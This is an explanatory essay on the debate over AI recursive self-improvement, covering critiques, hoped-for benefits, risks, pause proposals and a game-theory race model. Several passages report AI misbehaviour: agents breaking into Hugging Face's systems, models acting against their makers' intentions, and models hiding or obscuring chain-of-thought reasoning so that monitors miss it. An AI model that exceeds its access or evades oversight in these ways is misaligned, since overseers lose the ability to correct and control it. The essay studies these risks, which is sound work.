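Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies overlap, share founders and descend from twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. They say believers use the promise of utopia and the threat of extinction to justify expensive and unsafe projects, which draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as algorithmic discrimination and environmental damage.

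Parts of this history are easy to confirm. An Extropian coined "Singularitarian", Thiel funded both Yudkowsky's institute and DeepMind, and the institute employed Goertzel, who has written a cosmist manifesto. But the aim of general machine intelligence is older than most of the TESCREAL bundle. In the 1950s, decades before there were any Extropians, McCarthy and the other founders of AI wanted a program with human-level abilities. The philosopher Seth Lazar similarly criticizes the term "TESCREAL" as polemical and says it ignores other strands in the history of AI.

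Other critics say that the acronym lumps together people who disagree fundamentally. Ozy Brennan argued in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, that Gebru and Torres treat different philosophies as one movement and take thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. The people the acronym covers disagree most sharply about AGI. MIRI wants governments to stop the research that OpenAI is racing to complete.

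Gebru and Torres reply that those who promise utopia and those who fear extinction both believe AGI will decide the future of humanity, and that both help to make AGI seem inevitable and important. The two sides do share this belief, but that doesn't make them allies. The charge that both sides justify unlimited research is also hard to apply to MIRI, which campaigns for a halt.

Even an accurate history would not show that AGI is impossible or undesirable. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, and doctors who use them to test a new drug are not doing eugenics. An idea's origin can still be a good reason to examine it. If people who wanted to rank human beings shaped the modern concept of intelligence, researchers who measure machines against it should check what assumptions they have adopted with it. The concept's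 origin can't decide the result of that check, which would depend on its content.

Gebru and Torres's strongest argument is about testing and doesn't depend on history. Engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions. A bridge, for example, has a maximum load, and a hospital can test a tumour classifier on scans from its own machines. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues summarise the argument, nobody can do this for a system advertised as a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment", because it has no standard conditions. Gebru and Torres conclude that such systems are inherently unsafe, and they prefer ones with a defined purpose.

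One reply is that a system can be general while each use of it is specific. The hospital could test a general model on the same scans as its classifier and use the model only for that task. People also have general abilities, and medical boards license doctors without testing them on every patient they might meet.

This works well for the hospital but not for the developer, which sells the same model to millions of customers who will use it in ways nobody has listed. The comparison with doctors is also limited because AI models have much more uneven abilities. A medical board can learn a lot from an exam, since people who can diagnose a rare disease can nearly always do easier things as well. For an AI model, success on one task is a poorer guide to the next. The argument therefore gives developers a good reason to restrict a general system to the uses they have tested, but it doesn't show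 that a general system can't be built or that a narrow one would be safer at the same job.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, question how quickly self-improving or general AI would change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades and remained under human control. By "normal" they mean that AI, however important, is a tool whose effects depend on what people and institutions do with it, and that there is no need to think of it as a new species.

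These researchers distinguish four steps that people often confuse. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations and laws change to make good use of them. A better model directly speeds up only the first step. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had rearranged whole buildings around the flow of production and trained people to work in them.

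Adoption of AI is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program from the company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in practice it missed about two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent skill came from detecting that somebody else had noticed the illness. Hospitals have good reason to be careful with such tools, and more capable AI will still need trials.

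Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that "superintelligence" is a useful idea. They think that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters, and that people have always used tools to increase theirs. A fair comparison is therefore between an AI and people who have AI tools of their own. In some fields, such as predicting political events, they expect that no machine will do much better than people with these tools, because the world is too unpredictable.

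Their argument about adoption is convincing for hospitals and factories but much less so for recursive self-improvement, because the whole loop can run inside a few companies. Nobody has to license an AI before it edits another AI's training code, and the staff who build the tools are also the first to use them. At Anthropic, Claude took over most of the coding in little over a year. AI can also affect people who never adopted it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

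Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the number of AI papers has grown exponentially without an obvious matching growth in new ideas, partly because researchers crowd around whatever is popular. If automated researchers did the same, they could produce many papers but rather little progress. This argument depends on the same uncertain numbers as the other arguments about diminishing returns.

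CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a study from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see researchers' growing use of AI tools as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see only people using better software. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is similarly split over how important AI will have become by 2040. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that it will rank with electricity as a "technology of the century", and a combined 35% chance that it will reach one of the two higher levels, where the examples are agriculture and the rise of human beings.

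In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a statement in Asterisk with Kokotajlo and other contributors to *AI 2027*, whose views had seemed opposed to theirs. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", and that it would no longer be normal if this happened in the near future. Strong AGI is roughly a system that can do everything people can. They also agreed that it may not arrive this decade, that AI will be at least as important as the internet, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and governments should watch for one.

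Kapoor later helped run the 2026 study in which agents did all the engineering for two research papers, but reviewers rejected the work. The study supports the view that strong AGI had not yet arrived, at least for research without a score to improve. But it tested what AI can do, not how fast people adopt it. Once Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI would be an exception, the forty years it took to electrify factories can't be used to predict how soon a company might build it.

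## Should anyone pursue recursive self-improvement, given the risks?

Several people working towards recursive self-improvement (RSI) share many of their critics' fears. They disagree with the critics mainly about whether the benefits justify the danger and what one company can achieve by holding back while others continue.

### The hoped-for benefits

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Jeff Clune explains why he co-founded Recursive, a start-up that wants AI to redesign itself, even though the dangers have kept him awake many nights. He thinks superintelligence could cure every disease, give everyone an almost free personal education and meet people's needs without further damage to nature. He also believes humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, and that people who care about safety should therefore help build it.

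Even if someone will eventually build recursively self-improving AI, that is not enough to support Clune's case for pursuing it, because one more well-funded start-up may bring the date forward and leave less time to make it safe.

The medical benefits might also arrive slowly. Anthropic expects RSI to help science and healthcare, but points out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. If a drug takes one year to discover and ten to test, an AI that discovers it in a day saves only a year. Better-run clinical trials might save more time. A year still matters a great deal to people who are ill now, and anyone who proposes a pause has to weigh the harm that delay would do them.

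A more modest hope is that AI will become cheaper. Research that halves the computing power a model needs also makes it cheaper to use, and the almost free education Clune describes would depend on savings like this. Anthropic thinks robots might soon get better and cheaper too. But lower costs would also help anyone who wants to train a dangerous model and couldn't afford to before.

Some people want to automate AI research because it might solve alignment. Clune cites programs that he and his colleagues built to search other models for surprising abilities and failures, so that developers can fix them. Pachocki argues that progress on alignment has usually been closely linked to general progress in AI, and he wants automated researchers to look for more methods that advance both.

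In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) sees a contradiction in fully automating alignment research. People would have to build the AI that does the research, and building it is itself alignment work, the last they would do. If they get it wrong, they won't have another chance. Conitzer welcomes some help from AI and thinks an automated process would be better than nothing if recursive self-improvement (RSI) goes ahead anyway. His impression is that even the strongest supporters of automated alignment don't feel ready for RSI.

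Pachocki thinks the best argument for building much smarter models quickly is defence against other people's AI. Defenders could use them to secure important computer systems, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. Existing models already do some of this. In a few weeks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, and fixing them became the slow part. A smarter model won't help much with that if maintainers can't install fixes any faster. But it might still be needed against attacks that today's models can't detect.

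### What could go wrong

Today's models occasionally act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic warns that this behaviour could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors, until people lose control.

As an invented example, suppose a model misbehaves on one task in 10,000, and each successor misbehaves 1.5 times as often as the model that built it. After ten generations, the rate is about one in 170. If each model instead repairs more flaws than it introduces, so that the rate falls by a third each generation, the rate after ten generations is about one in 580,000. Nobody knows whether the rate would rise or fall, and Anthropic thinks people might not manage to build the tools needed to find out.

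Pachocki explains that flaws can survive training because developers often have one AI grade another's behaviour against written principles, and the graded AI may behave differently in situations the grading didn't cover. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, for example, refrained from manipulating people but ignored the spirit of other values OpenAI had taught them. An automated researcher with such a flaw could train it into its successor.

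People would then have to notice the problem. OpenAI's main method has been to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer. The company rewards good results but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve harder problems without writing it out.

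Kelsey Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that AI companies are deliberately making the risks worse, because handing AI development to AI necessarily reduces human oversight. A company could require a person to approve every step, but Conitzer doubts that this would provide much oversight. He asks whether a judge deciding on bail will ever overrule a program that labels the prisoner "high-risk". It would be even harder to overrule a superhuman AI arguing that a more capable one is safe.

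In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with RSI. One person couldn't imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part. The others' suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

Conitzer thinks the suggestions differed so much because people were imagining different outcomes. RSI might stall, produce a much stronger version of today's AI, or produce an AI that runs factories and robots for reasons people can still follow. It might also produce an AI that thinks in concepts beyond human understanding, and asking people for their opinion would then be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Better cybersecurity would help with a stronger version of today's AI but might be useless against an AI that nobody could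 understand. Conitzer doesn't know how anyone would work out which outcome to expect.

Even if people kept control of the AI, they could use it badly. Pachocki worries that power could become extremely concentrated once a few people with a large computer can do what used to take thousands of experts. RSI could make this worse, because whoever has the best automated researchers can use them to build better ones.

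Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, applied this point to Anthropic in a thread that Willison (2026) quoted. He argued that a company that has the best model and calls for a slowdown should stop its own staff from using that model. Howard would rather open RSI to as many people as possible than slow it down. That would spread the power more widely, but it would make a later pause much harder to arrange, since many more people would have to agree.

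### The case for stopping

Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, opposes autonomous RSI largely because of its speed. AI works much faster than people do, so research accelerates as AI takes over more of it. He expects people to lose the ability to monitor, understand or control the result. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) called for closing "the gates" to AGI and superintelligence and building other kinds of AI instead. In November 2026, he said that Anthropic should immediately stop pursuing RSI and push for a law requiring its competitors to stop too.

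MIRI also wants governments to halt the work. The institute set out to build a self-improving AI, and it still believes, as it did in 2000, that such an AI could become far more capable than people. But it no longer believes that great intelligence brings benevolence, or that researchers will learn in time how to give a machine good aims. Together, these views are a strong reason to oppose RSI.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't expect monitoring to solve the problem, and they illustrate why with a story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Conitzer describes it, the AI's thoughts gradually turn into something like a different language, with different concepts, so safeguards that look for bad thoughts fail to detect them.

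The weakest part of MIRI's argument is its confidence that alignment won't be ready in time. Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, so alignment research is making some progress. But he also says that progress on alignment may not keep far enough ahead of progress in intelligence. That possibility is enough to support MIRI's argument, because when a mistake could be permanent, people can have a good reason to stop without being certain of disaster.

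Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. This is a good objection to a halt that covers only some developers, which is why MIRI wants governments to act together.

### Building it while warning about it

Pachocki, who directs research towards RSI at OpenAI, writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared "safety bars", standards a company would have to meet before continuing. He wants the safety policies that companies now write for themselves to develop into widely mandatory rules, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

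Anthropic supports a pause if several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stop on the same terms and each can verify that the others have stopped.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Altman and Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The week after Amodei's call, Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) explains that "leading" means Claude could do most of a given task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

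Critics consider this hypocritical. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, says that Anthropic's executives "wear two faces", warning the public that RSI could lead to human extinction while telling prospective investors that it gives the company a competitive advantage. The institute also complains that Anthropic abandoned a promise to pause unsafe development and wouldn't support a California safety bill until lawmakers removed important provisions.

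Anthropic replies that one laboratory could pause immediately but would accomplish much less by pausing alone. Another company would take the lead, and the world would still have no process for deciding what to do next.

This is a reasonable answer to the demand that Anthropic stop alone. A company can consistently compete while asking for rules that would bind everyone, just as a fishing company can keep fishing while it campaigns for quotas. But the reply doesn't justify going as fast as possible. A company that is ahead could use part of its lead to go more slowly, and OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and remained a competitor. The complaint about the California bill is more serious than the charge of hypocrisy, because a company that says it can't stop without common rules should be willing to accept some.

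### When would each side start?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Conitzer uses game theory to show that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma only for certain levels of risk.

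In his model, two players each decide whether to start RSI. A player who starts gets a benefit of 1, but each project causes expected damage of r to both players. If one player starts alone, that player gets 1 − r and the other gets −r. If both start and the risks add up, each gets 1 − 2r. The table shows one player's payoff for three levels of risk, and for a case in which two projects are no more dangerous than one.

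| What happens | Risks add up, r = 1/4 | Risks add up, r = 3/4 | Risks add up, r = 3/2 | Risks don't add up, r = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 | −1/2 |
| Only this player starts | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Only the other player starts | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When r is 1/4, each player does better by starting, and both prefer the result to a world without RSI. When r is 3/4, each still does better by starting, but they both end up with −1/2 instead of 0, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If the risks add up, the dilemma exists only when r is between 1/2 and 1. When r is 3/2, for example, starting leaves a player worse off whatever the other does, so neither has a selfish reason to start.

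The last column describes a different problem, in which RSI either always ends in catastrophe or never does, and nobody knows which. A second project then adds no danger. If one player holds back, the other does best to hold back too. But if one player starts, the other does better to start as well and get −1/2 than to hold back and get −3/2. Both players holding back and both starting are therefore stable outcomes, although the second is much worse for everybody.

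Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one candle will burn all of it down. Both like candles, but neither would light one if they lived there alone. A neighbour who expects the other to light one anyway, though, may as well light one too and enjoy it. Conitzer thinks habit could lead them to do this, if they had always burned tiny candles and the shops suddenly sold only huge ones. AI companies have similarly grown used to pushing ahead with less dangerous systems.

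He thinks the risks probably fall somewhere between the two extremes. Suppose r is 3/2 and a second project adds half as much damage as the first. If both start, each gets 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, which is still better than the −1.5 it would get by holding back alone. So the neighbours' problem can arise even when the risks overlap only partly.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each company would start even if it were certain that the other had stopped, so an agreement needs penalties. In the flammable house, a company would stop if it were certain that the other had, so reliable inspections might be enough. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes a game-theoretic analysis by researchers with MIT and Columbia that likewise suggests rival AI companies could slow down together if they had enough trust and transparency.

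Real companies also disagree about r. A company that estimates r at 1/4 will start whatever the others do. If the risks overlap, a rival that estimates r at 3/2 then does better by starting too, so the least worried company can lead the others to start. The model also leaves out any extra reward for being first, which would make it harder to hold back. Conitzer's main reservation is that nobody understands the risks well enough to estimate r.

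### Asking for a way to slow down

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government, in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to back international work on technical and regulatory tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. At one point, the statement's website listed 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI. They want these tools in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not ask for one to begin.

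It is easy for a company to support a request like this, and OpenAI both helped with the wording and endorsed it. The statement may still be useful. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed it because it helps to establish "common knowledge" that the companies may need to coordinate. In Conitzer's flammable house, each neighbour needs that kind of knowledge about the other.

The tools to verify a pause would be difficult to build. Anthropic points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses general-purpose equipment. Countries have verified arms treaties, but it took them decades to develop the methods and the trust. An agreement would also have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

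Some possible measures are intrusive. A list that Clark summarised in his newsletter includes tracking important AI researchers, monitoring their computers and slowing the production of advanced chips. A government could abuse these powers, so a pause might reduce one concentration of power by creating another. Geoffrey Hinton, Pachocki and others suggested milder steps in a September 2026 white paper. *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that these include mandatory incident reporting, independent evaluators, safety requirements for testing powerful systems and ways to pause certain work.

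Money and rivalry between countries also make restraint harder. Axios reports that about 40% of the value of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that American companies and officials fear losing their lead to China. A verified international agreement could address the fear about China, but investors might lose a lot of money even if every country complied.

### Co-improvement

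A slowdown does not change the aim of the work. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, want developers to aim for AI that is good at doing research with people rather than AI that can do research without them.

People would build the first system and then work with it to choose a problem, decide how to measure success, think of methods, design and run experiments, and study the errors. The results would go into a better system, and the people would learn from the work too. Weston and Foerster argue that this would be safer, because people could steer at each step, and faster, because people and AI are currently good at different things.

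They observe that AI usually gets better at whatever developers train and test it for, as it did with programming. So they want new benchmarks and training data for skills such as helping a person identify a promising problem or plan an experiment. They care about the quality of the research, not the number of papers.

They do not specify how to score such a benchmark. One way would be to compare a team's score with its members' scores when they work separately. If people alone score 40, the AI alone scores 60 and the team scores 70, the people have added 10 points to the AI's score. Suppose the next model scores 85 alone and 86 in a team. The people now add only one point, and if they make the work take five times as long, a company in a race will be tempted to leave them out.

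The experiments of 2026 suggest that people still add a lot. The agents in the NeurIPS study, for example, might have done better with a human partner to question their decisions. But Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects, and their plan, if it succeeds, to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. Co-improvement is therefore more a different route to RSI than a permanent alternative to it, though people would have more chances to correct mistakes on the way.

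They want people to remain a necessary part of all decisions, but they don't explain what would keep people necessary once AI was better at the research. Companies can keep people involved without falling behind competitors as long as those people improve the results more than they slow the work down. After that, a company that kept them involved would be at a disadvantage unless its rivals had to do the same. Pachocki's shared safety bars could impose such a requirement. The rules would also have to give people enough time and information to disagree with the AI, or they would be in the same position as Conitzer's bail judge.
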